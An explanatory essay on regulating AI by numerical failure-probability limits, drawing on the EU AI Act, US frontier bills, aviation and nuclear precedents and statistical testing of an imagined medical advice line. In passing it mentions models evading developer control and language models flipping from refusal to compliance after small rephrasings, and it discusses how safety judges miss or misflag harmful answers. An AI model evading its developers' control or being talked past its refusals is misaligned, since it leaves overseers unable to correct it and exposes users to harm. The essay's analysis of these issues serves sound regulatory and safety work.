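# Probabilistic safety measures for AI systems as a basis for regulation

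## What AI safety law asks for and what it leaves unmeasured

A probabilistic safety measure for an AI system is a numerical limit on how often the system may fail in use. Aircraft makers already work to such limits. A flight-control function, for example, may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to assess the risks of their systems, and for some systems EU law also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. These rules rarely state what probability of failure is low enough or how to check it.

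In a hypothetical example, a health regulator must decide whether a hospital group may put an AI system on its telephone advice line. Testers give the system the same description of a heart attack 100 times, with jaw pain and nausea instead of chest pain. It sends the caller to an emergency department 97 times and tells them to rest overnight the other three times. Such variation is normal because a language model usually writes by drawing each next word or word fragment at random from a weighted list, so two runs on the same input can diverge early and end in different advice. Three bad answers in 100 may be a higher or lower error rate than that of the nurses who answer the phone now.

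Callers also phrase the same request differently, which adds another source of variation. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them in 5 to 20 percent of cases after small changes in syntax. A regulator who reads one good transcript, or a hundred from a single script, therefore learns little about how the system will handle future calls.

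### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as bad advice to a caller who is having a heart attack. A failure is an occasion when the system does something it must not do, such as telling the caller to rest. Harm is the resulting injury or loss, such as the caller's death at home. A failure does not always lead to harm, because the caller may ignore the advice and phone for an ambulance.

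Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose the advice line takes 2 million calls a year, and 2,000 of them, or one in 1,000, come from people with this kind of heart attack. If the system fails on 3 percent of those 2,000 calls, there are 60 failures, and if one failure in ten leads to a death, six people die. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. If a nurse reviews the calls and catches half of the failures in time, the residual risk is three deaths a year.

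Behaviour is stochastic when it can differ between runs on the same input because chance enters the system, as with the 97 good answers and the three bad ones. Behaviour is emergent when nobody specified it or predicted it from the system's parts, its training or smaller versions of it. The advice line would show emergent behaviour if it recommended rest more often to callers who mention the cost of an ambulance, though no one had built or trained it to do so. People often call both kinds of behaviour "unpredictable", but they pose very different problems for a regulator. Testers can measure a stochastic failure they already know about by running the system many times, but they may never think to test for an emergent one, even if it happens on every call of the relevant kind.

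### Two meanings of probability

The 3 percent in the example is a long-run frequency. If the testers repeated the same description many thousands of times, the share of bad answers would settle near a fixed value. That value would be a fact about the system and its input, regardless of what anyone believes.

Probability can also mean a degree of belief. An evaluator who puts a 3 percent chance on a new model helping an amateur build a biological weapon is stating how strongly she expects that event given her evidence, not how often it would occur in a series of trials. A colleague may say 10 percent on the same evidence without either of them having made a counting error.

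A failure probability can describe how often a system fails or how likely it is to have a defect, and a regulator needs to know which. Suppose two systems each have a 1 percent probability of failing on their first call. System A fails at random on one call in 100. System B either has a defect that makes it fail on every call or never fails, and its engineers put the probability of the defect at 1 percent. Over 1,000 calls, the expected number of failures is ten for both, but System A will almost certainly fail close to ten times, while System B will fail either every time or not at all. A single test call shows whether System B has the defect but reveals almost nothing about how often System A fails.

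Statisticians call variation due to chance, like System A's, aleatory uncertainty. The doubt about System B is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. Testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Most real systems involve both, since they have a true failure probability *p*, which is a frequency, and the value of *p* is itself in doubt.

For the most serious harms, more than the value of *p* is unknown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that specialists in catastrophic AI risk dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. It adds that analysts in this field usually convey their uncertainty through narrative or several alternative scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities.

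### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, risk is the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". The definition leaves open whether that probability is a frequency or a degree of belief.

The main safety test for individual systems is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, take measures against them and repeat this process throughout the system's life. The measures must be such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice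 it will often be the provider. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers for the view that providers largely certify themselves.

Article 9 also contains something close to a probabilistic safety measure. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. But it doesn't specify a threshold, a unit for counting failures, or a method for showing that a system meets the threshold. The makers of the advice line could choose "95 percent correct on our own test set" before testing begins and then argue that this suits the purpose.

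The drafting history suggests that lawmakers knew how much depended on the word "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the competing drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced as far as technically feasible. The final text keeps Parliament's wording on feasibility but omits "reasonably".

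Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that whether a risk is acceptable is unavoidably a value judgement. Their evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission insisted on reducing risk "as far as possible". The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Setting a numerical limit would still have required a value judgement, but others could have seen that judgement.

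None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of Article 9 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One stated reason is that the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply are late. The Legal 500 points out in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the new dates hold whether or not the standards arrive. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

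Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The unwanted outcome is fairly well defined, and the recitals allow its probability to stay above zero, but they again don't specify how high it may be.

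The Act imposes separate duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models concerning "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the systemic-risk duties. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code, which the European Commission presents in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

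The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to carry out risk modelling, which means specifying the pathways by which a model could lead to harm. They must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. This is the most explicit demand for a probability in any of these rules, but the permitted formats weaken it considerably. An estimate may be a score such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. The only quantitative example in the text uses letters as placeholders for the percentages.

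Signatories can then decide whether to release a model without using the probability. They write their own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers defined by the model's capabilities, and can choose to add risk estimates to those tiers. They have to justify the criteria and include a safety margin, but in most cases the limit is a capability threshold, which is a proxy for risk rather than a measurement of it.

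The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods of modelling and estimation. Jackson and colleagues observe that it never defines these methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. Two signatories could therefore assess similar models, one describing the risk as "unlikely" and the other as "4 percent", and both comply.

### The United States

American legislators have set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all the current US frontier AI bills define catastrophic risk by a high toll, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

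Much of the other AI safety legislation follows California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, but they choose the assessment thresholds themselves. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought it closer to California's approach.

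In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill known as AEGIS. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* traces the threshold to SB 53. In November the law firm Baker Botts described the text in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) as an early, private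 draft and one of several competing proposals, none of which Congress had passed by early December. The rival FRONTIER Act sets a similar threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

"Foreseeable" concerns what a careful person could know in advance, and "imminent" concerns how soon the event could happen. Neither word specifies how likely the event has to be. Evaluators might tell the judge there is a 1 in 500 chance that, over the coming month, a model will enable an attack that kills 10,000 people. The toll is far above 50 and the danger is close in time. The judge has to decide whether a 1 in 500 chance is enough to halt the model, but she has no threshold to compare it with. The developer's expert may put the chance at 1 in 50,000. Both figures are degrees of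 belief, so the judge can't use a count of past failures to tell which is right.

A severity threshold also leaves out harm spread across separate small incidents. Six deaths a year on the advice line, each from a separate call, would never meet a threshold of 50 in a single incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident", which determines what providers must report, covers a single death, but it applies after the event and doesn't limit how often such incidents may happen.

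SB 53, RAISE and AEGIS each specify a level of severity, but none of them specifies a probability, and the EU's acceptance tests specify neither. Levy and Perl also find that the major AI frameworks set no probability, though some vehicle rules do contain a number. They propose that a public authority set the highest failure probability it will accept, written δ, and that a system be certified only if statistical tests put an upper bound on its failure probability that is no higher than δ.

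## The argument for regulating by failure probability

The proposal to certify AI systems against a limit δ rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulation needs a test that a system can pass or fail.
2. Nobody can prove that a complex AI system never fails.
3. Testers can put an upper bound on a system's failure probability without predicting its individual outputs or understanding how it produces them.
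4. Other hazardous industries already regulate by such numbers.
5. A bounded failure probability is therefore a workable basis for regulating AI.

The first three premises hold up against the strongest objections, with some qualifications. The fourth needs more revision, because aviation and nuclear regulators rely on failure probabilities less than it suggests.

### A test that a system can fail

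Under Levy and Perl's proposal, the public authority that sets δ also sets the operating domain *D*, the range of uses the certificate covers. Anyone who repeats the test with the same δ and *D* either confirms or refutes the certificate. If the health regulator set δ at 1 percent of heart-attack calls, an advice line that told 3 in 100 of those callers to rest could not get a certificate on that evidence, however thorough its maker's risk file was.

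One objection is that plenty of safety law works without a pass mark. British law, for instance, requires companies to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. A pass mark could weaken this duty, because a company whose system passes with a 0.9 percent failure probability would have no reason to pay for a cheap fix that would lower it to 0.1 percent.

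But a duty of that kind also depends on numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring how often software fails is an important part of showing that risks are as low as practicable. It is hard to judge whether a fix is worth its cost without some estimate of the failures it would prevent. A regulator can also combine the two rules by setting δ as a ceiling and requiring companies to go lower where that is cheap. The premise allows other rules besides δ, but it requires a result that someone outside the company can check.

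### Three ways to show that a system is safe

The second and third premises concern what anyone can prove about an AI system. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) compare empirical testing, deterministic proof and what they call provable probabilistic safety. They write about machines such as self-driving cars and robots, but their definitions also fit the advice line.

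They start from a formula for residual risk. A scenario *x* is everything that happens in one use of the system, such as one call from a person having a heart attack. The function *f*(*x*) equals 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. How often each scenario occurs depends on the behaviour of the system, written φ, and of its surroundings, written π. Residual risk is the average of *f* over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs:

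residual risk = E[*f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from the distribution *P*(*x*; φ, π)

Because *f* is always 0 or 1 here, this average is the failure probability *p*. Suppose 90 percent of heart-attack callers describe their symptoms plainly, and the system fails 3 percent of them. The other 10 percent play their symptoms down, and the system fails 13 percent of them. Then *p* = 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.04, or 4 percent. If the share of callers who play their symptoms down doubles to 20 percent, *p* rises to 5 percent, even though the system is the same.

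Empirical testing estimates this average from a sample. Testers draw *n* scenarios from a simulator and count the share in which the system fails:

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)]

He and colleagues warn that the simulated system and its surroundings differ from the real ones, so the estimate may be much too low. Real-world tests avoid that problem, but for a car or a robot they are slow, expensive and dangerous.

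A deterministic proof must meet a stricter standard by showing that *f*(*x*) = 0 for every possible scenario. Researchers have managed this for small systems. Levy and Perl describe how Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions. The method needs full access to the network's internal values, which most companies keep secret. The underlying problem is also NP-complete, so the running time of every known general method can increase very steeply as the network grows. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Among larger systems, He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has shown to be crash-free on real roads.

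A critic of premise 2 could reply that better provers or faster computers may remove these limits. For a system like the advice line, though, two obstacles would remain. First, nobody has a mathematical definition of everything a frightened caller might say, or of every reply that amounts to telling them to rest. A proof about collision avoidance, by contrast, starts from a few measurements, such as distance and speed, and a precise definition of a wrong turn. Second, a language model that draws each word at random usually has some tiny probability of giving even a terrible answer. The claim that it never gives that answer is then false, so no prover could establish it.

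Proof can still cover part of a system. He and colleagues suggest that engineers prove no failure can occur within one region of scenarios, written Ω, and use statistics for the rest. On the advice line, a fixed rule might connect every caller who says "chest pain" to an ambulance dispatcher before the language model answers. Engineers could verify such a short rule, and the testers could then concentrate on the other calls.

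### Bounding what nobody can predict

Premise 3 is plausible because the average E[*f*(*x*)] is defined without reference to the system's inner workings. A tester who can sample calls from the operating domain and recognise a failure can estimate *p* even if the system's design is secret and nobody can predict its next answer.

The third approach, provable probabilistic safety, turns such an estimate into a bound. Its aim is to prove that *p* < δ, and He and colleagues derive a condition that is sufficient for this:

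observed failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < δ

Suppose the advice line fails on 4 percent of simulated calls, and the regulator has set δ at 5 percent. Sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of calls, might add 0.6 points. System error, the gap between the version in the simulator and the version that answers the phone, might add another 0.4, since real calls may have bad lines and background noise. Environment error is the gap between simulated and real callers. If 10 percent of simulated callers play down their symptoms but 20 percent of real ones do, this error adds 1 point, as in the calculation above. The bound is then 6 percent, so the system fails the test even though its measured failure rate was below the limit.

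The problem is that the testers need to know the environment error. If they had known that 20 percent of real callers play down their symptoms, they would have built that into the simulator. He and colleagues accept that this gap is hard to quantify. They suggest estimating it by comparing simulated scenarios with real ones and correcting the simulator where the two differ most. The limit on the sampling error also holds only at a stated confidence level. The method therefore does not yet justify the word "provable", and their claim that it is as reliable as deterministic proof holds only if someone has put sound limits on all three errors.

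These errors are smaller for some systems than for others. A car maker has to simulate a crash, but a hospital group can run the actual advice software on recordings of past calls without endangering anyone. That removes most of the system error, and the environment error then depends on how closely future callers resemble past ones. They may differ, and the software may also have emergent behaviours that no recorded call triggers. Premise 3 is sound for a bound tied to a stated operating domain, but the bound no longer applies if the domain changes.

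### Bounds that hold inside a model of the world

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, also seeks quantitative guarantees but uses a different method, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

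The last condition, "relative to the world model", limits what the proof establishes. Suppose that in the world model for the advice line, every heart-attack caller mentions at least one of 12 listed symptoms. A verifier might prove that the system fails fewer than one in 10,000 such callers. But a man having a heart attack might feel the pain in his jaw and report only a bad toothache. He falls outside the model, so the proof, though still mathematically valid, does not apply to his call.

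He and colleagues criticise this family of methods for a related reason. To cover every unusual case, modellers must make very broad assumptions, so the proof treats many harmless situations as dangerous. The resulting bound may be correct but too high to be useful. He and colleagues prefer to learn the distribution of scenarios from data, for example with generative AI, and to sample from it.

Their method also depends on a model of the world, and errors in that model make up the environment error. But an auditor can read and dispute an explicit model's assumption about the 12 symptoms, whereas a distribution implicit in a generative model is much harder to inspect. An explicit model can also cover cases that testers would never happen to sample. This matters most when people adapt to the system, as callers might if they learned which words bring an ambulance fastest. A failure frequency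 measured before they learned this is a poor guide to how often the system will fail afterwards. He and colleagues propose assuming the worst reasonable behaviour in such cases, so here the two approaches are similar.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Levy and Perl's main precedent for premise 4 is aviation. The US rule on airliner systems requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides numbers in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which groups failures by severity and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour.

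| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood in words | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
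| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to occur during the service life of all aircraft of that type combined. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 9 percent chance of happening at least once.

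The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that its systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

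Engineers then divide the allowance for each catastrophe among the parts that could cause it. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden until the other occurs. If the hidden fault is present one thousandth of the time, the second failure may have a probability of up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the second failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, inspections must be frequent enough that the hidden fault is present no more than 10⁻⁴ of the time.

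This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA expects engineers to look for shared causes, such as a fire that destroys both parts. The same caution would apply to an advice line where a second language model checks the first, because both may make errors with the same callers if they were trained on similar text.

The FAA also limits how far manufacturers can rely on calculated probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be, except in a few narrowly defined cases. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The guidance doesn't assign probabilities to pilot errors, because the FAA considers such estimates infeasible at present.

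### How aviation treats software

The most damaging objection to the aviation precedent is that regulators don't measure the failure rate of software. Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can observe. A software fault, like the possible defect in System B in the earlier example, is either present or absent, and if present it causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, because engineers can't identify every state it might be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests to run. It points manufacturers to "development assurance", in which they write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be.

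Research on software reliability explains this choice. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show that standard statistical methods would need an impractically large amount of testing to quantify reliability at the levels life-critical software requires. Running a single test rig for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. They also conclude that reliability growth models, which project future failure rates from the faults found and fixed so far, don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only claims of relatively modest reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore is more hopeful. He demonstrates that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but considers it unlikely to be practical in every case,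 and so unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards.

This undermines part of the analogy. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the industry's development standard. That record is evidence for a careful process, but it doesn't show that anyone verified a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as it was designed to.

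AI developers can't simply adopt the aviation process instead. Development assurance traces each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, but a neural network acquires its behaviour from training data, and no part of it corresponds to "send heart-attack callers to hospital". Measurement therefore matters more for AI than for aircraft software. It is also more feasible where the limit is less extreme. One failure in 1,000 heart-attack calls is a demanding standard for an advice line, but testers could check it with a realistic number of calls. Butler and Finelli's objection would still apply in full to an AI system that flies an airliner.

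### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had data on pumps and valves but almost none on the accident that mattered most, a core meltdown. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, tried to calculate the probability of a meltdown from data on the parts, an approach now called probabilistic risk assessment. A team under Norman Rasmussen produced the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

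The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the branches that end in a melted core. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the backup cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch contributes one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years. The total in WASH-1400 was about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. According to the press release, a given person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

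After a senior congressman complained about the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method as sound and a major advance, but they could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. The analysts had taken too little account of failures with a common cause, which lowered the estimates, and had not counted operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised them. The reviewers were certain only that the margins of error were much too narrow. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions".

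The reviewers also pointed out that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so such a calculation is always open to revision. In a footnote, one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a meltdown was well below the limit already set by experience.

In a policy statement that January, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk estimate unreliable. It still supported wider use of the method, with limits. Staff could use the calculations to compare designs or rank accident sequences by importance, but they could estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability only with adequate data and either a measure of the uncertainty or a cautious analysis. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

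Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misread. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. The study had proved useful for identifying important sources of risk, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. The method later became standard, and in the 1990s every US nuclear plant submitted its own assessment to the NRC.

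Experts still disagreed about the totals. In 1982 the contractor Science Applications found WASH-1400's probabilities too low, and an industry institute replied that the contractor's figures were too high by a factor of 30. He and colleagues cite this kind of disagreement as the main weakness of quantitative risk assessment, and they argue that sampling from real conditions avoids it. That is true only where such conditions exist. For a catastrophe that has never happened, analysts have to use trees instead, and in AI they still disagree about what the branches should be.

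### What the conclusion can support

Aviation and nuclear power support a weaker version of premise 4. Regulators in both fields use failure probabilities alongside engineering rules, and they give a probability more weight when the data behind it are stronger. The conclusion must also be narrower. A bounded failure probability is a workable basis for regulating failures that an observer can recognise and testers can sample in realistic conditions, provided the probability limit is high enough for testers to check. Bad advice to heart-attack callers meets these conditions, but the use of an AI model to build a biological weapon does not.

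One objection even to this narrower conclusion is that a certificate covering only measurable failures could make people too confident about the others, much as the WASH-1400 summary left readers with too favourable an impression of reactor risks. The FAA exempts emergency exits and other evacuation equipment from its probability rule because evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios or determine their probability. It instead requires particular design features or separate reliability tests for this equipment. An AI regulator could similarly set a numerical limit for wrong advice to heart-attack callers and require specific safeguards against failures for which nobody can assemble a representative set of test cases.

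## What the probability is a probability of

Suppose the hospital group tells the regulator that its advice line "fails with probability 3 percent". As before, the line takes 2 million calls a year, of which 2,000 are heart-attack calls, and it fails on 60 of those. Its failure probability is 3 percent per heart-attack call, 0.003 percent per call of any kind, and almost 100 percent per year of operation, because a year without a single failure is practically impossible.

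A failure probability has a definite value only when someone has specified four things. The failure event is the outcome that counts as a failure. The operating domain is the range of inputs, users and surroundings that the claim covers, and how often each occurs. The source of chance is whatever varies from one trial to the next. The exposure unit is the amount of use the probability refers to, such as one call or one year.

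A complete claim might read: "Over a year, at most 1 percent of calls to this line from people having a heart attack end without advice to go to an emergency department, when the software is at its usual settings and the servers are under their usual load." Changing any part of that sentence can change the figure by a large factor. A company that can choose the wording after testing can therefore pick the version that makes its system look safest.

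### The failure event and its judge

Defining a failure event requires a test that returns yes or no for every answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calls this test a safety oracle, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In one of the paper's experiments, an answer about making an explosive counts as harmful if it contains the name of any of three acids. This rule always gives the same result for the same text, but it would also flag a warning against handling those acids.

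This definition also makes harm irreversible, so an answer whose opening counts as harmful stays harmful whatever follows. If the advice line said "Rest tonight. No, on reflection, call an ambulance", that answer would fail under this definition but pass under one based only on the final advice.

Human judges can take context into account, but they too need a definition of failure. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale, assessing whether the model tried to comply, regardless of whether its instructions would work. Malicious code that doesn't run could therefore count as a failure. A regulator who counted only usable help as a failure would get a lower failure probability from the same transcripts.

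Because people can't read millions of answers, most testers use a language model to judge them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two models sort the same 35,005 answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Llama 3.1 70B classified 5.6 percent as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 8.3 percent. If partial compliance also counts as a failure, the figures rise to 13.0 and 19.6 percent. The measured failure rate thus varies by a factor of up to 3.5, depending on the judge and the definition of failure.

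Other judges disagree more. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a detector that checks only the opening of a reply agreed with a language-model judge on 52.2 percent of 410 responses, because it missed refusals phrased as redirection. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Medical advice is probably closer to the harder cases.

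### How the judge's errors limit the claim

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure probability is *p*, then

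share of answers flagged = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

Suppose the judge catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable answers, and the regulator has set δ at 1 percent. The judge would then flag 2.93 percent of the answers from a system exactly at the limit (0.02 + 0.93 × 0.01). Feng and colleagues lower this converted limit to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge's two rates, which they estimate from a small set of human-labelled answers. They then compare the flagged share with the lowered limit. One of their simulations combines 100 human labels with 10,000 from the judge and sets the limit at 25 percent. If the judge is poor, testers do better to use the human labels alone.

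The method is much less useful for rare failures. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, a language-model judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. The paper treats the failure rates measured by the judge as upper bounds on the true rates, which is reasonable for the mix of responses it tested. But a judge with that false positive rate would flag about 14 percent of a perfectly safe system's answers. Without a correction, it could not be used to show that any system met a δ of 1 percent.

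Even a far better judge can't measure a failure rate of one in a million. If a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent judges 10 million answers, about ten of them are real failures, but it also flags about 10,000 acceptable answers. The apparent failure rate is therefore about one in 1,000, or 1,000 times the true rate. The number of false alarms would also vary by about 100 from one test to the next through chance alone, so the ten real failures would make no noticeable difference to the total.

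Testers could try to subtract the false alarms, but they would need to know the false positive rate (FPR) very precisely. If they estimate it from *n* human-labelled acceptable answers, the typical error is √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / *n*). For a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, they would need about a billion labelled answers to reduce that error to one in a million, which is still as large as the failure probability they want to measure.

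Alternatively, people could review only the 10,010 or so flagged answers. In *SafeStart* (2026), two annotators working separately agreed on 97.3 percent of 587 responses, which were deliberately chosen to include cases where an automated judge had changed its verdict. In each disagreement one of them must have been wrong, so their average error rate was at least 1.4 percent. At that rate, a reviewer would confirm about 140 of the 10,000 false alarms as failures, alongside the ten real ones. Further independent reviews would remove many of these errors, but not those caused by an ambiguous definition.

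A false negative rate of 0.1 percent distorts the estimate much less. If a classifier misses one failure in 1,000 and raises no false alarms, the estimated failure probability is only 0.1 percent lower than the true one. But its developers may have measured the miss rate on familiar failures, such as advice to rest. If the rare failure is advice to take an antacid, the classifier might miss every case, and the measured failure rate would be zero.

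A judge's error rates can also change from one system to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy often drops to near chance as the tested model, attack style and topic vary. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors on the system they want to certify. The labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the study is much stronger evidence about false alarms than about misses.

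Regulators can avoid much of this problem by choosing an event that a machine records reliably. For example, the advice line's telephone log shows whether the system transferred a caller to an ambulance dispatcher within five minutes. But this event leaves out some harm, such as harm caused when the system transfers a caller but also says there is no hurry.

### The operating domain

A 61-year-old woman having a heart attack phones the line at three in the morning with jaw pain and says it is probably nothing. In the earlier example, the line fails 4 percent of all heart-attack callers but 13 percent of those who play down their symptoms, and she belongs to both groups. She also belongs to the group of women who phone at night with jaw pain, for which nobody has a failure rate.

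Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the event shows which class gives its probability. The narrowest class doesn't help because it contains only this one call, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100 percent. Broader classes provide more cases to count, but those cases resemble hers less.

A regulator needs to choose the classes of callers before testing starts, but it doesn't need to find the one true probability for each caller. It could set one limit for all heart-attack callers and separate limits for groups that an average might hide, such as women or people who speak little English. It must also specify how common each group is. Levy and Perl weight the conditions for a car's emergency braking camera, such as glare or a scratched lens, by how common they are.

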